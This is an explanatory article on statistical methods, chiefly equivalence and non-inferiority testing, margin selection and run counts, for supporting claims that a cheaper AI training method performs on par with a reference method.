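# How to show that a cheaper AI training method performs as well as a reference method

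## Why finding no significant difference does not show that two methods are equal

A parity claim says that one method of training an AI model performs as well as another. Papers make such claims with words like "on par", "comparable", "matches" or "lossless", usually about a new method that costs less than an established one. The evidence is often a statistical test that found no significant difference between the two, but such a result does not support the claim. Equivalence and non-inferiority tests can support it. They come from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

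The comparison behind a parity claim usually begins with a model that can already produce text but needs further training to behave as its developer wants. The developer trains one copy with the reference method, which is established and usually costs more, and another copy with the cheaper test method. A common reference method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF as training a reward model on human preferences, then using it to train the language model further. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on learning from preferences, lists heavy computing costs and sensitivity to the reward model among RLHF's drawbacks. It contrasts RLHF with methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on the preference data without a separate reward model.

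The developer then scores both trained models on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or asks raters which model gives the better answers. If the results are close and the difference is not significant, the developer reports that the methods are on par. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, write that machine-learning researchers repeatedly draw this conclusion, often from two or three runs per method. A run is one complete training of a model by one method with one random seed.

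### What an ordinary test measures

Suppose the reference method's model answers 71% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly and the test method's model answers 70%. Some of this 1-point gap may be luck in which questions the benchmark happens to contain. (Luck in the training runs also matters, and has its own section.) The standard error measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate from the true value. If one model is right and the other wrong on one question in ten, the standard error of the gap is about 1.0 point.

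The null hypothesis is the assumption that a test is meant to reject. In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that the true difference between the two methods is zero. The true difference is the one we would measure with an unlimited supply of similar questions.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress the role of those other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. In the example, the observed difference is one standard error from zero, which gives p = 0.32. This is not significant by the usual convention, which requires p below 0.05.

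A 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences that a test at the 5% level would not reject. It extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from about −3.0 to +1.0 points. If researchers computed such intervals from many valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. It is a mistake to conclude that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covered 55 studies of how people interpret these quantities and found this mistake, among others, even in people with advanced statistical training.

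Power is the probability that a test will find a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. If the cheaper method's true score is 2 points below the reference method's, a comparison on 1,000 questions has a power of about one half. About half the time, the developer would therefore find no significant difference and could write that the methods are "on par" despite the 2-point gap.

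### Why a non-significant result is so weak

*Beyond "non-significant" results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a non-significant result can occur because there is no meaningful difference or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. The p-value does not distinguish between these cases. In the example, the observed loss of 1 point lies exactly halfway between no loss and a loss of 2 points, and a test of either hypothesis gives p = 0.32. The data fit both hypotheses equally well, so they are not enough to conclude that the test method loses nothing.

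Ordinary significance testing also gives a developer who hopes to report parity a reason to test as little as possible. Suppose the test method is truly 5 points worse than the reference method, which most developers would regard as a serious loss. On 100 questions, with everything else as before, the comparison will be non-significant about two times in three. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models are "near-lossless", also points out that a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference.

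In a very large study, by contrast, a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant. On 100,000 questions the standard error would be about 0.1 points, so a loss of 0.3 points would be highly significant even though few users would notice it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, dropped the ordinary significance test because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would have been significant.

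Some researchers accept a non-significant result as evidence of equality only if the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference that would matter. This rule was once standard for comparing generic drugs with the originals. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that it can lead to the opposite of the right conclusion. Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), considered a case where differences of up to 20 units are acceptable and a small study measures a difference of 10.

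- With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power clears 80%, so the rule declares the drugs equivalent.
- With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant, so the rule no longer declares them equivalent, although the more precise data leave much less room for a difference of 20.

Users of the rule also misjudge its error rate. For drugs that differ by the full 20 units, the chance of wrongly declaring them equivalent reached 6% in designs with about 12 subjects and nearly 10% in larger ones, and its maximum approaches 20% as studies grow.

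### Reversing the hypotheses

No study can show that a difference is exactly zero. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a study can instead reject every difference large enough to matter. This requires a margin, written m below, which is the largest loss (or difference) that would still be acceptable. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, and justifying it is a separate problem.

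Write d for the true difference, the test method's score minus the reference method's score, so that a negative d means the test method is worse. The non-inferiority test has these hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: d ≤ −m. The test method is worse by at least the margin.
- Alternative: d > −m. The test method is worse by less than the margin, or not worse at all.

The equivalence test has these:

- Null hypothesis: d ≤ −m or d ≥ m. The methods differ by at least the margin in one direction or the other.
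- Alternative: −m < d < m. The methods differ by less than the margin.

Drug regulators often subtract the other way round. In the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the null hypothesis for a non-inferiority trial is C − T ≥ M, where C is the control (the established drug), T is the test drug and M is the margin. The test is the same either way, but anyone comparing published intervals has to check the sign.

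With these hypotheses, whoever claims parity has the burden of proof. A small or noisy study will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis, which leaves the claim unsupported. Knopov and Shvai give an example from Knopov's earlier experiments, which compared two ways of training an image model. The methods' average scores were within 0.006 of each other on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But with two runs per method, an equivalence test at a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33, so the averages could easily have been that close by luck.

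Schuirmann states that failing to reject the new null hypothesis means only that nobody has yet shown equivalence, and that a further study might. The failure does not show that the test method is worse.

### The two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test is "two one-sided tests" (TOST), which splits the null hypothesis into two halves and tests each separately. Penn State's course notes, *Statistical Inference*, call one test the non-inferiority test and the other the non-superiority test. Schuirmann's paper compared TOST with the 80% power rule, and Lakens gives a modern introduction.

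1. Fix the margin m and the error level α for each test, for example 5%.
2. Estimate the difference from the data, and its standard error SE.
3. Test the lower end. Compute t₁ = (estimate + m) / SE, and reject "d ≤ −m" if t₁ is at least c.
4. Test the upper end. Compute t₂ = (estimate − m) / SE, and reject "d ≥ m" if t₂ is at most −c.
5. Conclude that the methods are equivalent within the margin only if both tests reject. Report the larger of the two p-values.

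For large samples, the critical value c is 1.645 at α = 5% and 1.96 at α = 2.5%. Small samples need a somewhat larger value, from the t distribution. A non-inferiority test consists of step 3 without step 4.

In the running example, suppose the margin is 2 points. With 1,000 questions, t₁ = (−1 + 2) / 1.0 = 1.0, with p = 0.16, and t₂ = (−1 − 2) / 1.0 = −3.0, with p = 0.001. Only the upper test, t₂, is significant, so the data support neither equivalence nor non-inferiority. If the developer instead uses 10,000 questions and again finds a loss of 1 point, the standard error falls to about 0.32, t₁ is about 3.2, with p below 0.001, and t₂ is about −9.5. Both tests are now significant, so the data support equivalence within 2 points.

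Running two tests normally raises the chance of a false positive, so researchers correct for it. TOST needs no such correction. The true difference cannot be both below −m and above +m, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. A false finding of equivalence requires rejecting that true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most α.

A little algebra turns TOST into something a reader can check by eye. The condition t₁ > c is the same as

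estimate − c × SE > −m,

and the condition t₂ < −c is the same as

estimate + c × SE < m.

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a confidence interval, so TOST declares equivalence exactly when the whole interval lies between −m and +m, and a non-inferiority test succeeds exactly when the lower end lies above −m. In Schuirmann's two drug studies, the interval runs from about −0.9 to 20.9 when the standard error is 6 and from about 6.4 to 13.6 when it is 2. Only the second interval lies within ±20, so TOST declares equivalence only for the more precise study, as one would want.

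This also shows when a study has almost no chance of success. On 1,000 questions, the 95% interval reaches 1.96 points below the estimate. For the whole interval to stay above −2 points, the test method would have to score at least as high as the reference method in the study, whatever its true quality.

An interval also lets readers apply their own margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin that its data support. In the running example, the tightest margin for non-inferiority is about 3.0 points with 1,000 questions and about 1.6 with 10,000. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) advises against basing the main conclusion on this margin. Reading it off the interval is equivalent to testing one margin after another until the test fails, which can raise the error rate in a study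 that also tests secondary outcomes. The tightest margin is useful to report, but it does not replace a margin fixed in advance.

### Why some intervals are 90% and others 95%

With α = 5% in each test, the matching interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate and covers 90%, leaving out 5% at each end. Only one end of the interval can lead to wrongly declaring the methods equivalent, so the chance of that error is still at most 5%, even though 90% can look like a relaxed standard.

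Drug regulators usually set α, the chance of a false positive, at 2.5% for each test, which gives a 95% interval. The FDA says it is this cautious because a false finding of non-inferiority could put an ineffective drug on the market. The European Medicines Agency uses a two-sided 95% interval to test for superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence. The same interval therefore shows both whether the test method is within the margin and whether it differs significantly from the reference method at the usual 5% level.

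The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval can change the conclusion. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model trained by reinforcement learning with GPT-4o mini, using listeners' ratings on a 5-point scale and a margin of ±0.25. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, inside the margin, and the paper concluded that the two were equivalent. Widening that interval to 95% by the usual normal formula gives about −0.02 to just over +0.25, so the same ratings would narrowly fail to show equivalence under the regulators' convention. Neither convention is wrong, but anyone claiming parity should choose one before seeing the data and state which one they used.

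### Reading a verdict from the interval

With 10,000 questions, the 95% interval in the running example is about −1.6 to −0.4. The whole interval is below zero, so the test method is significantly worse. It is also above −2, so the test method is non-inferior at a 2-point margin. Both can be true because the loss is real but smaller than the developer had agreed to accept. The table lists the possible verdicts for a 2-point margin.

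| Verdict on the test method | Where the 95% interval lies | Example | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Entirely above 0 | +0.4 to +1.6 | Significant |
| Non-inferior | Above −2, and includes 0 | −0.8 to +0.4 | Not significant |
| Worse but non-inferior | Entirely between −2 and 0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Significant |
| Inconclusive | Includes −2 | −3.0 to +1.0 | Usually not significant |
| Inferior | Entirely below −2 | −3.6 to −2.4 | Significant |

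A difference can be "not significant" whether or not the result supports a claim of parity, so readers can't tell from that phrase alone which kind of result a paper has found.

The "worse but non-inferior" verdict is an ordinary outcome of a precise study, though many people find it odd. One of the FDA's illustrated trial results shows a drug that is inferior to the control but still meets the non-inferiority standard. The two-sided version, in which a difference is significant but within the margin, also occurs in AI evaluation. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models score equally well in both languages, within 10 percentage points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed. For four of them, a conventional test on matched puzzles also found a significant difference, of at most 4.8 points.

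A result can also be inconclusive when the difference is significant, if the interval excludes zero but crosses the margin. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* compared three pairs of methods for measuring a language model's confidence, using 198 questions from a hard science benchmark. All three comparisons were inconclusive at the preset margin, although one interval excluded zero.

A paper with an inconclusive result should claim less than "on par". *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested language models on turning 635 written rules into workflow diagrams, with an equivalence margin of ±5 points. One system built on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. It was equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only within ±7 points, and the paper reported "near-parity" rather than a match. Readers who would accept a 7-point difference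 can still use the result.

### One-sided and two-sided claims

A developer deciding whether to replace an expensive training method with a cheap one needs to rule out a drop in performance, but not an improvement. A non-inferiority test is therefore enough, and it supports the claim that the cheap method is "not worse by more than 2 points". The FDA treats non-inferiority as a one-sided question for the same reason, noting that a new drug that beats the control is non-inferior but not equivalent.

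A two-sided test is necessary when a deviation in either direction would be a fault. Regulators require one for biosimilars, which are close copies of existing biological drugs and must work as the original does. The same reasoning applies to a compressed AI model that its developer presents as interchangeable with the original. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* therefore tests whether a model is "near-lossless" using a margin on both sides. A two-sided test also suits measurements where neither a higher nor a lower score is always better. For example, if the score is the share of requests that a model refuses, a large rise makes the model less useful and a large fall may make it less safe. The upper and lower margins need not be equal in such cases, and Lakens notes that TOST works with unequal ones.

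Showing equivalence takes more data than showing non-inferiority. If the two methods are exactly equal, a study with 80% power and α = 2.5% in each test needs about a third more observations for equivalence, by the sample-size formula that Lakens gives. Developers who need only the one-sided claim can use the smaller sample, but they then have to describe the result as non-inferiority rather than equivalence. The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial will only rarely justify calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar". For example, an interval of −0.5 to +6.0 points shows non-inferiority with a 2-point margin, but it is also compatible with a difference of 6 points.

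## Choosing the margin

The tests described so far work with any margin, so a developer could get almost any training method to pass by setting the margin wide enough. Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem, and they look at two limits, which the FDA's guidance calls M1 and M2.

- M1 is the whole effect of the established drug over placebo. Nobody knows this effect exactly, so regulators take the cautious end of its confidence interval. A new drug that falls short of the established one by M1 or more may be no better than placebo.
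- M2 is the largest loss that would be acceptable in practice. It cannot exceed M1 and is often much smaller.

Past trials determine M1, while M2 is a judgment about how much a loss would matter to patients. A trial that rules out a loss of M1 shows that the new drug has some effect. To show that the new drug is "on par" with the established drug, meaning that it works nearly as well, the trial has to rule out a loss of M2.

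### The fixed-margin method

The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline works through an example of how to get from past trials to a margin. The guideline was still a draft in August 2026, after the public consultation had closed in May. It is due to replace the agency's 2005 guideline on margins, and details could still change. The example goes as follows:

1. Pool the past trials of the established drug against placebo, and compute a 95% interval for its effect. The estimate is 13 points, with an interval from 10 to 16.
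2. Take the lower end as M1, which gives 10.
3. Decide what fraction of the effect the new drug must preserve. The example uses 60%, so the margin is the other 40% of M1, or 4 points.
4. Run the new trial and compute a 95% interval for the new drug minus the established one. The new drug passes if the lower end is above −4. In the example the estimate is +5 and the interval runs from −1 to 11, so it passes.

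The "95%-95% method" is named after its two 95% intervals. The 60% is a minimum because the new drug keeps a larger share of the established drug's effect when that effect is larger. A new drug that loses less than 4 points keeps more than 60% of the effect if the true effect is 10 points, and more than 69% if it is 13.

All of this relies on the constancy assumption, that the established drug works about as well in the new trial as in the old ones. It may not if, for example, the new trial enrolls different patients or other care has improved. Suppose the drug's effect in the new trial is only 5 points. With the full M1 of 10 as the margin, a new drug could pass while being almost 5 points worse than placebo. With a margin of 4, any drug that is truly within the margin is still at least 1 point better than placebo. The European Medicines Agency therefore usually expects companies to use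 only part of M1, even when they only want to show that the drug beats placebo.

### The synthesis method

The synthesis method combines the old and new trials in one calculation and does not set a margin in points. Write T, C and P for the scores of the new drug, the established drug and placebo, and f for the fraction of the effect to preserve. The method estimates

(T − C) + (1 − f)(C − P),

where T − C comes from the new trial and C − P from the old ones. The new drug passes if the lower end of the 95% interval for this quantity is above zero.

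With the agency's numbers and f = 0.6, the estimate is 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2. The standard errors are 3.06 in the new trial and 1.53 in the old ones, which gives a combined standard error of √(3.06² + 0.4² × 1.53²) = 3.12. The interval runs from 4.1 to 16.3, so the drug passes by this method too.

The fixed-margin method is stricter than the synthesis method. It uses the pessimistic end of both the old and the new evidence, although it is unlikely that chance made both the established drug in the old trials and the new drug in the new trial look that much better than they are. In effect, it adds the two standard errors, which gives 3.06 + 0.4 × 1.53 = 3.67, compared with 3.12 for the synthesis method. Because the new trial in the example is small, the new drug has to beat the established one to pass, by about 2.0 points under the fixed-margin method and about 0.9 under the synthesis method.

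The synthesis method makes better use of the data, but it does not protect against a failure of the constancy assumption. The agency might accept it for showing that a drug beats placebo if the company justifies using it and preserves a fraction well above zero. The agency requires a fixed margin for showing that a drug is nearly as good as another, because a company must state the loss in points to argue that it is small enough for patients.

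### Why a retained fraction is not enough

Neither calculation determines how large a loss is acceptable. The European Medicines Agency does not accept "preserves 80% of the effect" as a practical justification unless the company also considers what losing the other 20% would mean for patients. A fixed percentage can allow more harm when the established drug is more effective. If that drug prevents 40 deaths per 100 patients, a rival that preserves 80% of the effect could allow 8 more deaths per 100.

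The agency suggests several better ways to justify a margin. A company can cite earlier trials in the same field where experts judged a difference of a given size to be relevant or irrelevant. It can consult specialists and patients, or relate the score to outcomes that patients notice. The margin should also be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still consider effective. Some fields have an agreed "minimal clinically important difference", the smallest change that matters to patients, and the agency expects an irrelevant difference to be smaller than that.

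The agency also warns against choosing a margin just because a trial of affordable size can meet it. If no feasible trial can rule out a loss that matters, the company should acknowledge that it cannot show what it hoped to.

The temptation to choose a margin that the benchmark can meet is strong in AI evaluation, where many benchmarks are small. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and on one question in ten, one model is right and the other is wrong. The 95% interval for the difference in their scores then extends about 4.4 percentage points to either side of the estimate. Even if the two models get the same score, the test can succeed only with a margin above 4.4 points, so a developer might choose 5. That margin would be based on the size of the benchmark rather than on how large a difference users would accept. If users would accept only half that margin, the developer would need about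 four times as many questions or would have to make a weaker claim.

### Setting a margin for a training method

In a test of an AI training method, the starting model serves as the placebo, which makes M1 much easier to obtain than in a drug trial. Drug companies have to rely on old trials because giving patients a placebo is often unethical when an effective drug exists. A developer can score the starting model in the same study and on the same questions as the two trained models.

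Suppose the starting model answers 59% of 3,000 questions correctly, and training with the reference method raises this to 71%, a gain of 12 points. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 28% of the questions, the 95% interval for the gain is about 10 to 14 points. M1 is the lower end of that interval, 10 points. A margin of 2 points then preserves at least (10 − 2) / 10 = 80% of the gain.

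A developer who instead takes the reference method's gain from a published paper is again relying on the constancy assumption. The gain may not carry over if the paper used a different starting model, different prompts or another way of scoring.

M1 also shows which benchmarks can support a parity claim. Suppose the interval for the reference method's gain on a second benchmark is 1 to 3 points. M1 is then 1, so a 2-point margin is too wide. If the true gain is 1.5 points, the starting model is non-inferior at that margin without any further training, and a large enough study would show it. If the interval for a benchmark includes zero, no margin makes sense there, and the developer should leave that benchmark out of the parity claim. The developer must decide this, and set the margin, before anyone sees the test method's scores.

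M2 must still be justified separately. In the example, a loss of 2 points means 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the answers are for, how easily users notice a mistake and how much harm a mistake does them. The agency's grounds apply fairly well here. A developer could check which losses in past model updates led to complaints and which went unnoticed, or ask users to compare answers from models whose scores differ by known amounts. If the developer has declined to release a model because it scored 2 points lower, 2 points is too wide a margin.

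### Testing the effect retained directly

Because all three scores come from one study, a developer can also test the effect retained without going through a margin in points. Let T, C and P now be the scores of the test method, the reference method and the starting model. The effect retained is the share of the reference method's improvement that the test method also achieves:

(T − P) / (C − P).

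The claim is that this share exceeds f. Provided that the reference method really does improve on the starting model, C − P is positive, and multiplying both sides by it gives

T − P > f(C − P).

Moving everything to the left gives

T − fC − (1 − f)P > 0.

The test succeeds if the lower end of the 95% interval for the left-hand side is above zero. Setting f = 0 tests whether the test method beats the starting model, and setting f = 1 tests whether it beats the reference method. The expression is the same as in the synthesis method, but every term comes from the same questions.

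Each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The estimate is the average of t − fc − (1 − f)p over all questions, where t, c and p are the three models' scores on a question. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these per-question values divided by the square root of the number of questions. This accounts for the three models' tendency to get the same questions wrong.

In the example, let the test method's model answer 70% correctly. The estimated effect retained is 11/12, or 92%. For f = 0.8, the estimate of T − fC − (1 − f)P is 70 − 56.8 − 11.8 = 1.4 points. If the test method's model differs from the reference's on 10% of the questions and from the starting model on 28%, the standard error is about 0.55 and the lower end of the interval is about +0.3. The data therefore support the claim that the test method retains at least 80% of the gain. (The interval allows for luck in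 the questions but not in the training runs.)

The same data narrowly fail the test with a 2-point margin. The loss is 1 point with a standard error of about 0.58, so the interval for T − C extends down to about −2.1. The two results differ because retaining 80% of the estimated 12-point gain allows a loss of 2.4 points, whereas the fixed margin was based on the cautious figure of 10 points for the gain. If a developer chose 2 points because users would object to a larger loss, the data have not shown that the loss is acceptable, whatever fraction of the gain the test method retains. The effect-retained test is therefore useful alongside a margin in points, but not as a replacement for it.

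Before testing, the developer should check that the interval for C − P is clearly above zero. If the reference method is worse than the starting model, a test method that makes the model worse can satisfy the inequality.

OpenAI researchers used a similar fraction in 2023 when they introduced research on weak-to-strong generalization, which studies how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. Their "performance gap recovered" is the strong model's improvement over the weaker model, divided by the improvement it would have shown if it had trained on correct labels. The fraction is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 if the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

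The performance gap recovered is calculated in the same way as the effect retained, but from a different zero point. Weak-to-strong research uses the supervisor's score as zero, while a parity claim uses the score of the model before either method is applied. A gap recovered of 80% and an effect retained of 80% are therefore not comparable. Both fractions become unstable when the gap is small. If the reference method gains only 2 points, a chance shift of 1 point in the test method's score moves the fraction by 50 percentage points. The form with T, C and P avoids the division, and the same rearrangement would turn the performance gap recovered into a proper test.

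### Rare harms need their own margin

A margin that suits accuracy can be far too wide for rare failures. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers are harmful. With a 2-point margin, the test method could pass as "non-inferior" with any rate below 3%. It could therefore produce nearly three times as many harmful answers, or up to 20,000 more per million answers.

Suppose 5% of the starting model's answers were harmful and the reference method cut this to 1%, a reduction of 4 points. A test method with a rate of 3% retains only half of that reduction. Averaging harmlessness into an overall quality score would hide the loss, because a 2-point change in one of ten equally weighted components moves the average by only 0.2 points.

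The European Medicines Agency treats safety as a separate objective, with a margin that reflects an acceptable increase in risk. For an AI model, a developer might decide to accept at most 1.5 times as many harmful answers from the test method as from the reference. If the reference's rate is known to be 1%, the margin is 0.5 percentage points. If the developer also has to estimate the reference's rate, they can subtract 1.5 times that rate from the test method's rate and check that the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference is below zero.

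Testing against such margins takes a lot of data. Suppose both models have a true harm rate of 1% and tend to fail on different prompts. For 80% power with a 95% interval, a 2-point margin needs about 400 prompts and a 0.5-point margin about 6,200. The ratio-based test needs about 10,000, because multiplying the reference rate also multiplies its uncertainty. Prompts designed to provoke harmful answers raise both rates and so reduce the number needed, but the result may not hold for ordinary use.

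Even if a model trained with the test method gives no harmful answers in 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for its harm rate still extends to about 0.37%. If the reference method's rate is 0.1%, the test method's could be more than three times as high.

A developer who sets one margin for quality and another for harm should require the test method to pass both. As with TOST, this needs no correction for multiple testing. But when the methods are on par, the test method is less likely to pass both than to pass either one alone, so the study has to be large enough for the harder of the two, usually the one for harm.

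### Margins in recent machine-learning papers

Machine learning has no agreed way to set the margin for an equivalence test. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much the choices vary.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, based the margin on measured variation. The paper studies probes, small predictors that read information from a language model's internal activations. It tested whether a linear probe does as well as a small neural network, with a margin of ±0.03 on a correlation. That margin is twice 0.015, because researchers who use a probe have to choose which layer of the model to read, and switching among the three best layers changed the correlation by less than 0.015.

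This is a reasonable start, since a difference similar to the effect of an arbitrary choice is unlikely to matter much. But the tolerance describes how much the measurement varies, not how large a loss would be important, so a less stable measurement would get a wider margin. The paper could have made a better argument for a margin of 0.03. It counts correlations of 0.15 or less as a lost signal, and the healthy models in its main controlled comparison all score about 0.21 or more. The margin is half of that gap, so a loss within it could not bring a healthy model down to 0.15.

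In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate how far ten models' answers to 62 questions departed from an expert's answer. Eight models had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. They tested whether these eight were equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points, and repeated the test at 3 and 7. All 28 pairs passed at 5 points, and 24 passed at 3.

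Checking several margins helps readers who would have chosen a different one. The reason for choosing 5 points is weaker. The paper argues that 5 points is small compared with the gap of 30 to 48 points between these eight models and the two best ones. That gap was measured in the same study, so it cannot justify a margin that was supposedly fixed in advance. The gap was also only 19 points in one subject area. Even if it had been known beforehand, a small share of a large difference can still matter, as the regulators' warning about retained fractions implies.

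The paper's passes at a 3-point margin are also hard to reconcile with its published intervals. DeepSeek and Qwen both have a deviation of 80.5%. Aledhari and colleagues describe a test that treats the two models' scores as independent. With the published intervals, that test would give a 90% interval for the difference that extends about 3.2 points each way, so this pair should fail at 3 points. The paper does not include it among the failures. A question-by-question comparison might well be precise enough, but the paper does not describe one.

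*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, the listening study from the previous section, justifies its 0.25-point margin with a rule of thumb that a difference matters once it reaches half a standard deviation. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.88, which gives a margin of 0.44 under this rule, and the paper presents 0.25 as more cautious. A margin based on this rule grows when listeners disagree more, even if their needs stay the same. The paper calls the margin predefined but also says that the equivalence test followed an ordinary test that had found no significant difference.

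The study's 90% interval lies inside the margin but starts at +0.002, so it also excludes zero. At that level, the ratings show both that the models are equivalent within the margin and that the small trained model is slightly ahead of GPT-4o mini. Neither result holds at the 95% level. The evidence would have been much stronger for a one-sided claim that the small model is not worse by more than 0.25, because even the 95% interval is far above −0.25.

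A larger problem is that M1 is unknown, because listeners did not rate the small model as it was before training. They might have rated that version within 0.25 points of GPT-4o mini too, in which case the test could not show that training had improved the model.

*Disentangling Locality and Entropy in Ranking Distillation* (Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2025) compared ways of training search models and defined the margin as a percentage of the difference between the two models' mean scores. No result can pass such a test, because the margin shrinks with the difference. At 5%, a difference of 2 points gives a margin of 0.1 points, and a difference of 0.2 points gives a margin of 0.01, so in both cases the difference is 20 times the margin. If the scores are identical, the margin is zero, and no interval with any width fits inside it.

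The paper nevertheless marks many pairs of models as equivalent, so the analysis probably used another margin, perhaps a percentage of the mean score. That explanation doesn't fully fit either, because the text gives the percentage as 5% and the caption of the results table gives it as 1%. The table also marks scores of 0.653 and 0.679 as equivalent, a difference of about 4%, on a test set with only 43 queries. A reader cannot tell from the paper which differences Parry and colleagues ruled out.

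A margin must not depend on the difference it is used to judge. A percentage of the reference method's score meets this requirement, but it doesn't account for the starting model's score. For a reference score of 71%, a 5% margin is about 3.6 points. To stay within that margin, a method must keep most of the gain from training if the starting model scored 40%, but it could pass with no gain at all if the starting model scored 69%. None of the four papers justifies its margin by what users of the models would notice or accept.

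### Whether lower cost justifies a wider margin

The test method is usually cheaper, and a developer may feel that this justifies a larger margin. If training costs a tenth as much, perhaps a loss of 4 points is acceptable where the limit would otherwise be 2.

The European Medicines Agency has considered the equivalent argument for drugs, and agrees that a modest loss of effect can be worthwhile if a drug has a meaningful advantage elsewhere, such as fewer side effects or an easier way of taking it. But it weighs such advantages when it assesses the finished trial, and does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason to plan the trial with a wider margin than usual. It advises companies to show that the drug works and then to demonstrate the advantage separately.

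The agency is partly concerned that the advantage may never appear. That concern matters less in AI, because a developer often knows the cost of a training run before evaluating the model. For an internal decision, giving up 4 points of accuracy to cut costs by 90% may be sensible, and the developer can set a margin that reflects that trade.

A published parity claim is different, because other people have to interpret it. If the margin widens with the saving, "on par" means something different in every paper, and the cheapest methods can lose the most quality and still count as equal. Someone who reads "on par at a tenth of the cost" will also assume that the saving comes with equal quality, when the developer has already used it to justify lower quality. The worse answers often go to people who don't share in the saving.

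Small losses can also add up, because a cheaper method that passes may become the reference for the next one. If five methods in a row each lose 2 points, together they lose the whole 10-point M1 in the example, even though each passed its own test. Developers can prevent this by keeping the original reference method in later comparisons.

It is better to set the margin as if both methods cost the same and to report the saving next to the result. If the cheaper method fails at a 2-point margin but the confidence interval rules out a loss of more than 4 points, the developer can write that it "loses at most 4 points and costs a tenth as much". Readers can then decide whether the saving is worth the possible loss. The developer could also spend the saving on more data or longer training with the cheaper method, and compare the two methods at equal cost. If the cheaper method then scores significantly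 higher, the developer can claim that it performs better for the same money, without needing a margin.

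## How many training runs a parity claim needs

The worked examples so far have treated each trained model as fixed and accounted only for chance in which questions the test includes. They can therefore support a claim about two particular models. A claim about the two training methods also has to account for how much the results would vary if the developer trained the models again.

### Claims about models and claims about methods

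The random seed affects things like the order in which a model sees its training data, so retraining with another seed produces a different model with a different score. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. These scores span 7.7 points, and the team had already spent weeks interpreting smaller differences between training recipes and datasets.

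Suppose they had called the first run the reference method and the second the test method. They would have measured a 7.5-point loss between two identical methods. The loss would have been highly significant in a test on the 1,000 questions because the second model really is worse than the first, but the method didn't cause the difference. A real loss can also go unnoticed if the worse method happens to have a lucky run.

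*Why2Speak* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, with three runs for each of two rewards, and measured an effect called behavioral dependence. With one of the rewards, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, even though the second had the opposite sign from the other two.

One run of each method, tested on enough questions, can support the claim that one finished model performs as well as the other. That is all someone choosing between those two models needs. Someone who plans to train a new model with the cheaper method needs to know that the method itself performs as well, which takes several runs of each method to show.

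### Two sources of luck

Knopov and Shvai describe the problem with a two-level model. Let μ be a method's average score over all the runs it could produce. One run's observed score is then

μ + a + e,

where a is the luck of that training run and e is the luck of the questions. Write σ² for the variance of a and v for the variance of e. If every run answers its own fresh set of questions, the variance of an observed score is τ² = σ² + v. With n runs of each method and the same variance for both, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

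SE = √(2τ² / n) = √(2(σ² + v) / n).

More runs shrink both parts of this error, but more questions shrink only v. Suppose scores are near 70% and the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 1 point. With one run per method, the standard error is about 2.5 points with 1,000 questions and 1.6 with 10,000. Adding more questions cannot bring it below 1.4 points, so a 95% interval extends at least 2.8 points to either side. Five runs per method would lower the minimum standard error to 0.6 points.

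### When every run answers the same questions

Developers usually test the models from all runs on the same benchmark. If its questions happen to be unusually hard, every score is lower, and much of this effect cancels when the developer subtracts one method's average from the other's. Using the same questions also makes the scores of repeated runs vary less than they would if each run were tested on new ones.

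The developer can then estimate τ as s, the standard deviation of the observed scores across runs. Because s already includes any question luck that differs between runs on that benchmark, the developer should not add v separately. In one collection of 25 models that Knopov and Shvai examined, all 25 gave the right answer on 82% of the questions. There, v was 3.6 times as large as s², so adding it would have raised the required number of runs from 5 to 20 per method.

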